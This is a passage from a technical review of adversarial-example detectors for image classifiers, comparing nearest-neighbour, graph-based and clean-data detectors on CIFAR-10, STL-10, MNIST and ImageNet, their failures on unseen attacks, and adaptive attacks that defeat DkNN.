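**Condensed reference sets.** The class averages and shared covariance matrix used for Mahalanobis distance can take about 1% of the space the stored examples take. The covariance matrix accounts for most of that 1%, so storing a separate matrix for each class removes the saving when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and vectors of 1,024 numbers, separate matrices would hold over a billion numbers, compared with 82 million in LNG's reference set.

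**Vector indexes.** Search software can also group the stored vectors into clusters and search only the clusters nearest to the input. With 60,000 vectors in 250 equal clusters, searching the nearest ten takes 2,650 comparisons, including 250 to choose the clusters. Product quantisation splits each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the position of the most similar entry in a short list. With 64 pieces and one byte for each, a vector of 1,024 numbers shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 64, and LNG's ImageNet set shrinks from 328 MB to about 5 MB. Both techniques can miss true neighbours, and their effect on DkNN and LNG is untested.

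### BEYOND: comparing an input with copies of itself

BEYOND, which He and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, needs no reference set because it creates neighbours by altering the input. It relies on a second network, trained without labels to give an image and its altered copies similar representations.

BEYOND checks an image as follows:

1. It makes 50 copies by combining flips, crops, colour changes and conversion to greyscale.
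2. The second network computes a representation of the original and of each copy, and predicts a label for each copy.
3. BEYOND counts the copies whose label matches the protected classifier's label for the original.
4. It also counts the copies whose representation is close enough to the original's, using cosine similarity.
5. If either count is too low, it flags the image.

The idea is that an attacker can move one image's representation fairly easily, but the attack is weaker in altered copies of the image, so the copies disagree with the original. BEYOND needs no adversarial examples because He and colleagues set its thresholds on clean images, for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

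The table compares AUCs, with LNG trained on the attack used in the test:

| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | LNG | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 61.55% | 99.88% | 98.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.22% | 91.39% | 99.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 61.52% | 89.74% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 52.12% | 84.03% | 99.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 59.46% | 98.82% | 99.27% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 89.16% | 99.53% | 97.59% |
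| ImageNet | PGD | 78.00% | 98.42% | 96.26% |
| ImageNet | CW | 68.91% | 86.05% | 95.46% |

BEYOND beat LNG in five of the eight tests without being trained on any attacks. He et al. copied LNG's figures from the original paper because LNG's code was not public. Their DkNN figures are almost identical to those of Abusnaina et al., so they probably understate how well a well-tuned DkNN can perform.

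The detection rates are less impressive than the AUCs. In separate tests with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, BEYOND caught 82.80% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and 61.05% of FGSM images on ImageNet. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the rates fell to 69.50% and 51.74%. The ImageNet result may be weaker because the second network labelled only 68.30% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.86% for the classifier, so the two networks often disagree about clean images too.

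He and colleagues also compared the costs:

| | LNG | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.286 billion | 0.715 billion |
| Parameters | 8.33 million | 20.62 million |
| Time | 9.22 seconds | 1.12 seconds |

By these figures, BEYOND is about 2.5 times as large as LNG but eight times as fast. The speed advantage is doubtful, because Abusnaina and colleagues measured about 1.5 seconds for LNG, which would make BEYOND only about a quarter faster. The BEYOND paper does not state the hardware or how many images each time covers, and it gives no time for DkNN.

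The size comparison is also incomplete. LNG's parameter count can't include its ImageNet reference set, which holds up to 82 million numbers. BEYOND has to run its second network on 51 images for each input. If one pass takes 0.715 billion operations, the total is about 36 billion. A defender can reduce this by making fewer copies of the input, and He and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 50.

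He and colleagues multiply the three resource measures together, which gives 16.5 for BEYOND. They report 20.5 for LNG, but the figures in the table multiply to 22.0. The lower number matches the slightly smaller LNG in the 2022 version of their paper. Either way, the product is little help in deciding whether a defender with limited memory or limited time should prefer BEYOND.

### Replacing the classifier

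Replacing the classifier makes the stored representations useless, so the defender has to keep the original examples and run them all through the new network.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested whether a detector can survive such a change. Their detector, GraphRectify, uses four layers' representations of the input instead of stored examples, but it depends on the classifier just as DkNN and LNG do. They switched between three classifier designs on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, and used attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector. These are the average AUCs:

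| Detector for the new classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Old detector without adaptation | 29.9% |
| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0% |
| Old detector adapted with GraphRectify | 87.7% |

An AUC of 29.9% means the old detector usually gave attacks a lower score than clean images, partly because the attacks were designed to lower the detector's score. Some of the unadapted detectors also had to use untrained, random connections to the new classifier, because its layers had different sizes.

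GraphRectify keeps the old graph classifier and learns to translate the new network's representations into a form it can use. For each of the four layers, it compresses the output to a vector v of 128 numbers. It also runs the same image through the old classifier to get a matching vector u, then corrects v:

v′ = v + 0.1 × tanh(R(v, u))

R is a small trained network. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so the correction changes each number by at most 0.1.

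The main drawback is that the old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced u with zeros, the AUC fell to 81.9%, lower than that of a newly trained detector.

Adaptation also needs enough data. With 1% of the training data, a new detector averaged 78.9% and GraphRectify 76.4%. With 5% or more, GraphRectify was ahead on average, though on STL-10 it needed 25%. Its largest advantage was on SVHN, where it reached 93.8% and a new detector reached 81.9%.

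These results do not show whether a similar correction could convert a stored reference set for use with a new network. Such a correction would probably help LNG more than DkNN, because DkNN needs only one pass through the new network for each example and no training.

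## What happens when the attack was not in the reference set?

LNG detects some unfamiliar attacks almost as well as familiar ones, but on others its AUC drops most of the way to the level of random guessing. Abusnaina and colleagues trained LNG only on CW images and then tested it on their other attacks. They ran the same test on LID.

### Training on CW and testing on other attacks

The table compares these AUCs with those of detectors trained on the attack used in the test. Hu and colleagues' detector has one column because its figures did not change.

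| Dataset | Attack | LNG, trained on this attack | LNG, trained on CW | LID, trained on this attack | LID, trained on CW | Hu et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 99.88% | 98.51% | 73.56% | 71.15% | 84.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 91.39% | 63.14% | 67.95% | 61.27% | 58.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 84.03% | 58.47% | 56.25% | 55.57% | 53.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 98.82% | 94.71% | 85.93% | 66.11% | 95.83% |
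| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.48% | 97.01% | 90.71% |
| STL-10 | FGSM | 99.40% | 88.08% | 80.84% | 69.59% | 57.86% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 99.35% | 69.20% | 74.12% | 56.06% | 86.45% |
| STL-10 | AutoAttack | 99.37% | 68.49% | 73.44% | 55.80% | 64.01% |
| STL-10 | Square | 82.20% | 90.32% | 73.78% | 62.98% | 80.64% |
| STL-10 | Boundary | 100% | 100% | 99.86% | 100% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 99.53% | 96.85% | 99.26% | 90.58% | 72.59% |
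| ImageNet | PGD | 98.42% | 89.61% | 98.14% | 52.45% | 86.00% |
| ImageNet | Boundary | 100% | 99.93% | 100% | 96.16% | 63.20% |

On CIFAR-10, LNG fell from 41 points above guessing to 13 for PGD, and from 34 to 8 for AutoAttack. On STL-10 it lost about 30 points on both attacks, and on ImageNet it lost 9 on PGD. Its results for Boundary barely changed. For FGSM, it lost between 1 and 3 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but 11 on STL-10.

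The size of the alteration explains only part of this pattern. PGD had the smallest L-infinity limit, at 0.02, compared with 0.05 for FGSM and 0.10 for Boundary. But Square and AutoAttack both had a limit of 8/255, and on CIFAR-10 the CW-trained LNG reached 94.71% on one and 58.47% on the other.

LID had the largest single drop. On ImageNet, it matched LNG at detecting PGD after training on PGD, but scored 52.45% after training on CW. A defender who looked only at the results for seen attacks would have had no reason to prefer LNG. On CIFAR-10, LID lost fewer points than LNG on PGD and AutoAttack, mainly because its scores were lower to begin with.

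Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that LNG beats the other methods on unseen attacks by a significant margin, and that training on a strong attack such as CW makes it robust to others. The rankings mostly support the first claim. LNG had the highest AUC in 10 of the 13 tests and tied with LID in another. But its lead was small on the attacks that lowered its AUC most. On CIFAR-10, it led LID by 1.9 points on PGD and 2.9 on AutoAttack. Hu and colleagues' detector beat LNG in the other two tests, slightly against Square on CIFAR-10 and by 17 points against PGD on STL-10.

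The second claim is harder to support. An AUC of 58% is of little use to a defender, even if every other detector scores lower. Abusnaina and colleagues also tried only CW as the training attack. Training on each of the six attacks in turn and testing on all six would give 36 results for CIFAR-10, and they report 11.

In one case, however, LNG did better when the attack was not in its training data. Against Square on STL-10, it scored 90.32% after training on CW and 82.20% after training on Square itself. Training on the attack being tested should not lower the score, so either the Square images made poor training data or results vary by several points between training runs. Such variation would be more likely because STL-10 had only 1,000 reference images, and fewer after the researchers removed the misclassified ones. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but the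 falls of 25 to 30 points are too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

### Where LNG's losses could come from

When Abusnaina and colleagues switched from PGD to CW, they changed several parts of LNG at once. Each change could account for some of the loss.

If the reference set holds CW images, a PGD image may land where the set has no adversarial examples. Suppose PGD pushes a picture of a cat deep into the region for dogs, while the stored CW images lie near the boundary between cats and dogs. The PGD image's neighbours would then all be clean dog images, and its graph would look like that of a clean dog image.

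The graph attention network learns which patterns separate clean images from CW images, so its training doesn't encourage it to learn patterns that only PGD produces. The parameters t and θ, which set the distance at which LNG joins two neighbours, are fitted to the same images because LNG learns them together with the network.

Abusnaina and colleagues chose k = 5 using FGSM images and kept it throughout, so the choice of k cannot explain the gap between seen and unseen attacks, although another value might have improved either result. They chose the edge threshold by its validation performance but do not say which attack they used for validation. If it was the training attack, the threshold could also have contributed to the gap.

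The published ablation cannot separate these causes, because its classifiers always trained on the attack in the test. Combining it with the unseen-attack results fills three cells of a larger experiment. These are the AUCs for PGD on CIFAR-10, assuming that the CW-trained version also stored CW examples:

| Stored adversarial examples | Classifier trained on PGD | Classifier trained on CW |
|---|---|---|
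| PGD | 91.39% | Not tested |
| None | 85.62% | Not tested |
| CW | Not tested | 63.14% |

Removing the stored PGD examples lowered detection performance by about 6 points when the classifier was still trained on PGD. Performance fell another 22 points when the classifier was trained on CW instead and CW examples were added to the reference set. This hints that the classifier's training matters more than the stored examples, but the added CW examples might also have caused some of the second drop.

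A crossed experiment would test the missing combinations of classifier and reference set. If a CW-trained classifier did well with PGD examples in the reference set, the main problem would be the missing examples. If it stayed near 63%, the main problem would be the classifier. If it did better with no stored adversarial examples than with CW ones, the CW examples must have been hurting its performance. The researchers would need to set k and the edge threshold without using PGD or CW, and repeat each training run several times to measure random variation.

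### Why a clean reference set is not always enough

The original DkNN uses no attack examples, so it cannot overfit to an attack through its reference set. It can still do much better against some attacks than others, as it did with CW and BIM in Papernot and McDaniel's tests.

A classifier trained on DkNN's scores can overfit, however. Both Cohen and colleagues and Abusnaina and colleagues added a logistic regression of this kind. Suppose it receives the share of neighbours that disagree with the predicted label at two layers:

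| Images | Disagreement at an early layer | Disagreement at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10–60% | 0–5% |
| CW | 50–90% | 40–60% |
| PGD | 50–90% | 0–5% |

Two regressions that use the same stored examples could detect different attacks. One trained on clean and CW images would rely on the last layer, because that layer separates the two groups perfectly, and it would classify nearly every PGD image as clean. One trained on clean and PGD images would have to use the early layer, where it could catch most images from both attacks but would raise some false alarms.

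LID's 46-point drop on ImageNet may be a real example, because the original LID also combines a clean reference set with a regression trained on attacks. If Abusnaina and colleagues kept that setup, the regression alone caused the drop. But they may have changed it, since they describe training the rival detectors on an augmented reference set.

### A new setting of the same attack

An attacker may only need to change a setting in a known attack. CW has a confidence setting, κ, which is the lead that the wrong class must have over every other class before the attack stops. The attack stops as soon as the label changes if κ = 0. With κ = 10, the network assigns the wrong class a probability at least 22,000 times that of any other class, because softmax turns a lead of 10 into a ratio of e¹⁰.

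Ma and colleagues trained LID on CW images with κ = 0. Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that images with a higher κ get past that detector. They then asked whether LID would recover if it trained on the stronger images. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the networks that Ma and colleagues had released. The table shows their CW results on CIFAR-10, for detectors trained on the same κ and for detectors trained on a mixture of all five values:

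| κ | AUC, same κ | Attacks caught, same κ | AUC, mixture | Attacks caught, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 84.18% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 83.18% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 82.24% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 82.00% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 82.09% | 41.65% |

Even when LID was trained on the same κ used in testing, it caught fewer than half the attacks once κ reached 20. Mismatch between training and testing therefore doesn't fully explain the failure at high κ. Adversarial images made with a higher κ also seem to show less of the signal that LID measures, at least on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the share caught fell from 58.56% at κ = 0 to 31.45% at κ = 30, then rose to 48.89% at κ = 40.

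Training on the mixture did not help at high κ, and it halved the share of κ = 0 attacks that LID caught. A logistic regression can learn only one weight for each layer's score, so fitting the strong attacks may have replaced the weights that worked for weak ones. Lu and colleagues do not state the false-alarm rate at which they measured these shares, so the comparison between columns is more reliable than the shares themselves.

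They also tried EAD, an attack that takes CW's objective and adds a penalty on the total size of the pixel changes. EAD generates many candidate images and picks one by a rule. On CIFAR-10 with κ = 0, LID caught 64.71% of the images picked for the smallest total change, but only 42.92% of those picked for the smallest combined penalty. In both cases, LID had trained on images from the same version of EAD it was tested on.

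The attacker can also make the images on a different network. Lu and colleagues made CW images on one network and sent them to another, which LID protected. On CIFAR-10 with κ = 0, LID detected only 1.01% of them, but the protected network still labelled 96.30% correctly, so few of the attacks had succeeded. The MNIST result for κ = 40 is more serious. The network labelled only 5.24% of the images correctly, and LID detected 36.29%. About 61% of the images were both mislabelled and undetected.

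### Recent tests of other detectors

Two recent detectors did much better on unseen attacks. Neither uses stored neighbours, but their tests show how LNG could be evaluated more fully and where such an evaluation can mislead.

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) detect adversarial images without using the protected network. They compute 51 numbers from each image. Most describe the strength and direction of local changes in brightness, and others describe the balance of fine and coarse detail. A small classifier uses these numbers to label the image as clean or adversarial. They trained it on one attack and tested it on others, using FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images.

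Here are three of the pairs for their best classifier, an ensemble of decision trees called XGBoost:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | PGD | 99.35% | 99.90% |
| PGD | CW | 91.60% | 99.80% |
| CW | DAmageNet | 89.84% | 99.25% |

When the training and test attacks matched, accuracy was at least 99.5%. On the unseen attacks in the last two rows, accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points, but AUC barely fell. The classifier still ranked nearly all adversarial images above clean ones, but the threshold it had learned from one attack was wrong for another. A defender who saw only the AUC would miss this problem. Setting the threshold on clean images might solve it.

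Training on CW prepared the classifier well for PGD, but training worked less well in the reverse direction. LNG had trouble with PGD after training on CW, so the training attack that transfers best may differ between detectors.

Yang and colleagues also tested HSGL, a detector that compares which units in the network are active. Its accuracy was at least 98% on seen attacks, but in the transfer tests it averaged only 84% to 86%, depending on which of four attacks it was trained on. The averages for both detectors are slightly inflated, because they appear to include a mixed test set that contains the training attack. In *FeatureLens*, any difference in how the researchers prepared clean and adversarial files could also have inflated the classifier's accuracy, because statistics of fine detail can reveal how an image was resized or saved.

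*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and two colleagues, 2026) turns the network's computation into a graph. The nodes are the units that respond strongly to the input, and the edges carry the network's weights between them. A graph network then classifies this graph. Unlike LNG's graph, which places an input among other examples, this one shows how a single input passes through the layers.

The detector was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and a component of AutoAttack), which use the classifier's gradients, and three black-box attacks (Square, SPSA and SIA), which do not. When trained on the white-box attacks, it had an accuracy of 98.33% on each of the black-box attacks. When trained on the black-box attacks, it had an accuracy of 100% on FGSM and the AutoAttack component and 96.67% on PGD.

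These figures are encouraging because the two groups of attacks rely on different access to the classifier. But the test was easier than the one LNG faced, because its L-infinity limit was 0.3, 15 times the limit that Abusnaina and colleagues set for PGD. The test also seems to have been tiny. The percentages fit a test set of 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, in which 98.33% means one mistake. One false alarm in 30 clean images is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 17%.

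### Fitting detectors on clean data only

The most direct remedy is to build the detector without attack examples. The defender describes what clean representations look like and flags any input that doesn't fit. Because the detector isn't fitted to any particular attack, its results on known attacks should be a fairer guide to its performance on new ones.

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, gives one of the broader tests. He fitted six standard detectors on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured their average AUC over 16 attacks on AlexNet, an older image classifier. He did this once with the last hidden layer and once with all the hidden layers joined into one long vector:

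| Detector | Last hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.7% | 20.8% |
| Kernel density | 90.9% | 28.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.4% | 16.5% |
| Isolation forest | 85.3% | 17.5% |
| Gaussian mixture | 84.7% | 17.6% |
| One-class SVM | 51.2% | 35.6% |

K-nearest neighbours on the last hidden layer did almost as well as the best of the six. Armenta also ran Lee and colleagues' full method, with layer weights learned separately for each attack. It averaged 93.7%, 2 points more than a Mahalanobis detector fitted without attack examples, so for this network and these attacks, the examples improved detection only slightly.

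The second column shows a danger of fitting on clean data. An AUC of 16.5% means the k-nearest-neighbour detector ranked the clean image as more suspicious in about five pairs out of six. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 83.5%, but a defender with only clean data cannot know that they need reversing. Choosing between one layer and all of them has the same problem, because someone has to test the options on attacks, which are then no longer unseen. DkNN might not fail in the same way, because it searches each layer separately instead of joining them.

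The averages may also hide poor results on individual attacks, since a detector can average 90% over 16 attacks and still miss one of them. The result may not hold under harder conditions either. Abusnaina and colleagues tested on a deeper network and deliberately chose small changes. In their tests, the simpler nearest-neighbour detector, which also used only the final hidden layer, scored between 53% and 76% on CIFAR-10.

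In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) computed LID scores for clean images, fitted a kernel density estimate to them, and flagged inputs with unusual scores. On CIFAR-10, a single detector averaged 72.1% across eight attacks, with 61.0% on PGD and 65.6% on CW. Mahalanobis scores reached 85.9% with the better of two methods for modelling clean data. Training a classifier on each attack improved the results for both kinds of score.

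AutoAttack was an exception, with LID scoring 97.1%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack leaves more traces because it combines several attacks. A simpler explanation is that they let it change the input about ten times as much as PGD, with a limit of 0.3 rather than 8/255.

Their own detector, HEAD, averaged 94.9%. It uses two kinds of measurement that need no neighbours. One looks at the pixel patterns that vary least among clean images. If clean images have variance λ in some direction, an alteration of length ‖Δx‖ can multiply it by up to

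1 + ‖Δx‖² / λ

With ‖Δx‖² = 0.01, the variance can double where λ is 0.01 but grow by only 0.1% where λ is 10. The other measurement is how sharply the network's error curves around the image. HEAD came much closer than LID to the accuracy of a classifier trained on attacks, so a clean-only detector's accuracy may depend more on what it measures than on how it models the measurements.

These results are not quite free of attack data either. Cheng and colleagues searched over settings for the density estimate and reported the best performance. If they measured that performance on the eight attacks, the attacks influenced the choice of settings, though much less than they would influence a trained classifier.

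### Blind spots and false robustness

A clean-only detector can still miss a whole kind of input if its distance measure ignores the relevant change. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Ali Borji reversed the usual attack by altering images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the network still gave the original, correct label with nearly full confidence. In a pilot with five people, their accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered images to about 8% at the largest changes.

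Borji set each detector to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity then flagged 0% of the altered images, and one based on Mahalanobis distance flagged 100%. The altered images' representations pointed in nearly the same direction as those of clean images, so cosine similarity did not separate them. Mahalanobis distance separated them because the alteration moved the representations in directions in which clean examples hardly vary. The Mahalanobis detector was less reliable on a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, where it flagged at most half of the altered images.

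The network labels these inputs correctly, so they fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example, and failing to detect them is not an ordinary security failure. But the result matters for DkNN, which also uses cosine similarity and might well give such an image high credibility, even though it looks like coloured noise to a person.

The same paper shows that a badly calibrated threshold can make a detector look effective. One of its detectors estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class. When Borji set the threshold on the examples he had used to fit the detector, it flagged 100% of images from an attacker who was trying to evade it, but it also wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images. After he reset the threshold on separate clean images, it flagged none of the attacker's images.

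This happens because a detector fits the data used to build it more closely than it fits new data. Suppose the fitting examples lie at distances of up to 10 from their class averages, while most new clean images lie between 9 and 14. A threshold of 10 accepts every fitting example but rejects most legitimate inputs. Any attack will also exceed it, so the detector seems to catch every attack, seen or unseen. DkNN avoids this by keeping its calibration set separate from its training data. A defender who tests any detector on unseen attacks should first check its false-alarm rate on clean images that were not used to build it.

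### Training on more attacks

Another remedy is to keep attack examples but use several kinds. Adding more confidence settings made detection worse for LID but better for *NeuroTrace*. Ben Hmida and Khan trained one detector on all six CIFAR-10 attacks, and it was at least 99.75% accurate on each, compared with 96.75% to 99.00% for detectors trained on one attack. The larger training set may explain some of the gain, and a graph network can learn several different patterns where a logistic regression cannot. However, all six attacks were in the training data, so this result doesn't show whether the detector would catch a seventh.

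Nobody has published such a test for LNG. Storing adversarial copies from all six attacks that Abusnaina and colleagues used would increase its CIFAR-10 reference set from 10,000 images to 35,000, and six out of every seven would be adversarial. With k = 5, a clean input might have few clean neighbours, so the defender would probably have to choose k again or store more clean images.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, try to choose the training attacks systematically. They found that earlier detectors coped fairly well with a few conventional attacks, such as BIM, PGD and CW, but did poorly and erratically on newer ones. They blame the habit of training on a single attack, often picked at random. Their method works as follows:

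1. Train a network to tell attacks apart, so that images from the same attack have similar representations.
2. Measure how much the representations of each pair of attacks overlap.
3. Group similar attacks into clusters.
4. Pick one attack from each cluster so that together they cover as much of the representation space as possible.
5. Train the detector on the chosen attacks and adapt it to the new one.

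Grouping the attacks helps a defender avoid redundant training. Training on both BIM and PGD, for example, takes more work than training on either one but adds little information.

The last step uses domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained on labelled data from one source so that it works on data from another. The usual form needs unlabelled examples from the new source, so a defender would need a sample of traffic that includes the new attack, but wouldn't need to know which inputs were adversarial. Peng and colleagues report better generalisation than earlier detectors, particularly for very small changes. Their method suits a service that can collect inputs and update its detector regularly, but it offers less protection against the first use of a new attack.

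In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. *MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applies this to attacks that change over time. The defender needs a few labelled examples of the new attack, so someone must already have caught it. The method speeds up the response after the first incident, but it isn't designed to recognise an attack that nobody has seen.

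Both approaches would suit LNG better than the original DkNN. A defender could add a few examples of the new attack to LNG's reference set without retraining the graph classifier. This could recover much of the lost accuracy if missing references cause most of the loss, but would achieve little if the classifier causes it. A defender could therefore also use the crossed experiment to decide how to respond to a new attack.

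### Holding out each attack in turn

All of these remedies need to be tested on attacks that were not used to build the detector. Researchers can do this by leaving out one attack, building the detector with the others, testing it on the missing one, and repeating the process for each attack. With six attacks, they would train six detectors, or 30 if they trained each one five times.

For the test to be fair, related attacks must be held out together. AutoAttack includes Square and a version of PGD, so a detector trained on those two has already seen most of AutoAttack. The held-out attack must also not be used to choose k, the layers, the edge threshold or which saved version of the model to keep. Lu and colleagues' results suggest holding out some attack settings as well, such as the higher values of κ.

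The detection threshold also needs care, since Yang and colleagues saw accuracy fall while the AUC stayed above 99%. Researchers can use separate clean images to set the threshold so that, for example, 1% of them are wrongly flagged, then report the share of adversarial inputs the detector catches from the attack left out of the reference set.

Evaluations should report the worst result as well as the average, because an attacker who can try several methods will keep the one that works. On CIFAR-10, the CW-trained LNG averaged 83% over its five unseen attacks, but its worst result was 58%.

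## Do these detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

DkNN does not hold against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker can make it mislabel every MNIST digit, with a smaller average change than the one that fools an adversarially trained network without DkNN. The credibility score still makes the attack harder, because getting a wrong label with high credibility takes a larger change. LNG kept most of its AUC in the LNG paper's own adaptive test, but the attacker in that test never tried to lower the graph classifier's score.

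### Why a neighbour vote gives no gradient

Gradient attacks need an output that responds to small changes in the pixels, but DkNN's output depends on a count of the neighbours' labels. Suppose a digit has 200 neighbours labelled 3 and 100 labelled 8. A tiny change to a pixel shifts the digit's representation slightly, but its nearest neighbours almost always stay the same. The count is still 200 to 100, so the gradient is zero. At the rare points where an example with a different label replaces one of the neighbours, the count jumps and has no gradient.

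If an attack fails only because it has no gradient to follow, the defence can look more robust than it may be. The attacker could instead try moving the image towards every possible group of k stored examples, but even 2,000 examples contain about 265 trillion groups of five.

In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner solved the problem by replacing the hard cut-off with a smooth one. In a neighbour search, a stored example gets a vote if it lies within a distance η of the input, where η is the distance to the k-th neighbour. Their attack picks 75 training examples from one wrong class and looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

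Σ_λ Σ_i σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x′)‖ − η_λ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4u))

Here f_λ is the output of layer λ and x_i is one of the 75 examples. Each term is near 1 when the example is outside the cut-off and near 0 when it is inside. With η = 1, the values are:

| Distance | Gets a vote? | Smooth value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | On the cut-off | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | No | 0.88 | 0.42 |
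| 3 | No | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The slope is the rate at which the term falls as the image moves closer to the example. It is large for an example just outside the cut-off, so ordinary gradient descent moves the image towards that example until the example gets a vote. The slope is almost zero for an example at distance 3, so the attack uses little of its allowed change to the image on that example.

Sitawarin and Wagner set η once, to the average distance between a training example and its k-th nearest neighbour. Recomputing it would require a new neighbour search at every step.

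### Results on MNIST

The attacker knew the network's weights, the training and calibration sets, the value of k and the distance measure. The comparison is between the smooth attack and Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack, which imitates one guide image at the first layer. The perturbation sizes and credibilities are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Limit | DkNN accuracy | Mean L2 size | Mean credibility |
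|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Guide image | L-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 | 0.08 |
| Smooth | L-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 | 0.10 |
| Guide image | L2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.435 | 0.14 |
| Smooth | L2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.375 | 0.38 |
| Smooth | None, but larger L2 changes penalised | 0% | 2.164 | 0.05 |

With the same L-infinity limit of 0.2, DkNN kept nearly 89% accuracy against the guide-image attack but 17% against the smooth attack. At a limit of 0.3, the smooth attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

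Papernot and McDaniel argued that an attacker must imitate the wrong class from the first layer onwards. But in an example from Sitawarin and Wagner, most of the altered digit's first-layer neighbours still belonged to the correct class. The wrong class won the vote in the later layers, and almost every neighbour in the last layer had the wrong label.

Some of the L2 attacks changed the digit's meaning, for example by thinning the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. Most of these changes were subtle, but they partly support Papernot and McDaniel's view that a successful attack can produce an ambiguous digit. The L-infinity attacks usually spread the change over the whole image and left the digit readable.

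Rejecting inputs with low credibility stopped only part of the attack, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility. A cut-off of 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%, and 28% of the adversarial digits at an L-infinity limit of 0.2 still passed. At a limit of 0.3, DkNN mislabelled every adversarial digit, and the defender would have accepted 43% of them.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

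The smooth attack had a weakness of its own. It fixed the cut-off distance and the 75 examples at the start, and both became less suitable as the image moved. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, made four main changes:

- The attack updates the cut-off and the chosen examples at regular intervals.
- Half of the chosen examples come from the correct class, and the attack pushes the image away from them.
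- The attack starts several times, including from nearby images of other classes, so that it is less likely to get stuck.
- A term drops to zero as soon as its example is on the desired side of the cut-off, so the attack stops spending effort on it.

They checked both attacks on a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels. With k = 1, an exact method by Yang and colleagues can find the smallest change that fools the classifier, which averaged 2.48 for images of the digits 3 and 5. The 2019 attack needed an average change of 3.43, which overstated the classifier's robustness by 39%, and the 2020 attack needed 2.75, an overstatement of 11%. The exact method took about 30 hours and the 2020 attack about five minutes.

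They then attacked several defences, using 100 correctly labelled MNIST digits for each. The table gives the mean L2 size of the change that fooled each defence. "AT" means the underlying network was adversarially trained. They used the CW attack on the two networks without neighbours.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 98.78% | – | – | 1.40 |
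| Network alone, AT | 96.47% | – | – | 2.83 |
| DkNN | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| DkNN, AT | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| Single-layer DkNN | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
| Single-layer DkNN, AT | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
| Web-scale search defence | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
| Web-scale search defence, AT | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |

On an ordinary network, DkNN increased the change an attacker had to make to an input from 1.40 to 1.75. Adversarial training alone increased it to 2.83. Adding DkNN to the adversarially trained network raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points but reduced the required change to 2.46.

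These figures are upper limits, because a better attack might find smaller changes. The comparison also depends on how close CW and the 2020 attack each come to the true minimum for their targets. The gap between 1.75 and 2.83 is large enough to matter, but the smaller gap between 1.26 and 1.40 might come from the choice of attack.

The single-layer variant shows how much a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, June 2019) proposed searching for neighbours in only one layer. Its most robust version used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Fooling this version took a mean L2 change of 3.07 on MNIST, compared with 2.3 for an earlier defence. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and Wagner reported 2.30 for their best model. They measured these changes with a version of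 the 2019 attack and warned that it probably did not find the smallest ones.

One of their own results supported the warning. A version with L-infinity adversarial training seemed very robust until they tried the Boundary attack, which needs no gradient and found changes averaging about 2.0 that fooled it. The 2020 paper does not retest the autoencoder or the CIFAR-10 model. But the two single-layer versions it does retest lost 22% and 28% of their apparent robustness, so the June 2019 figures are probably too high as well.

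### The web-scale search defence

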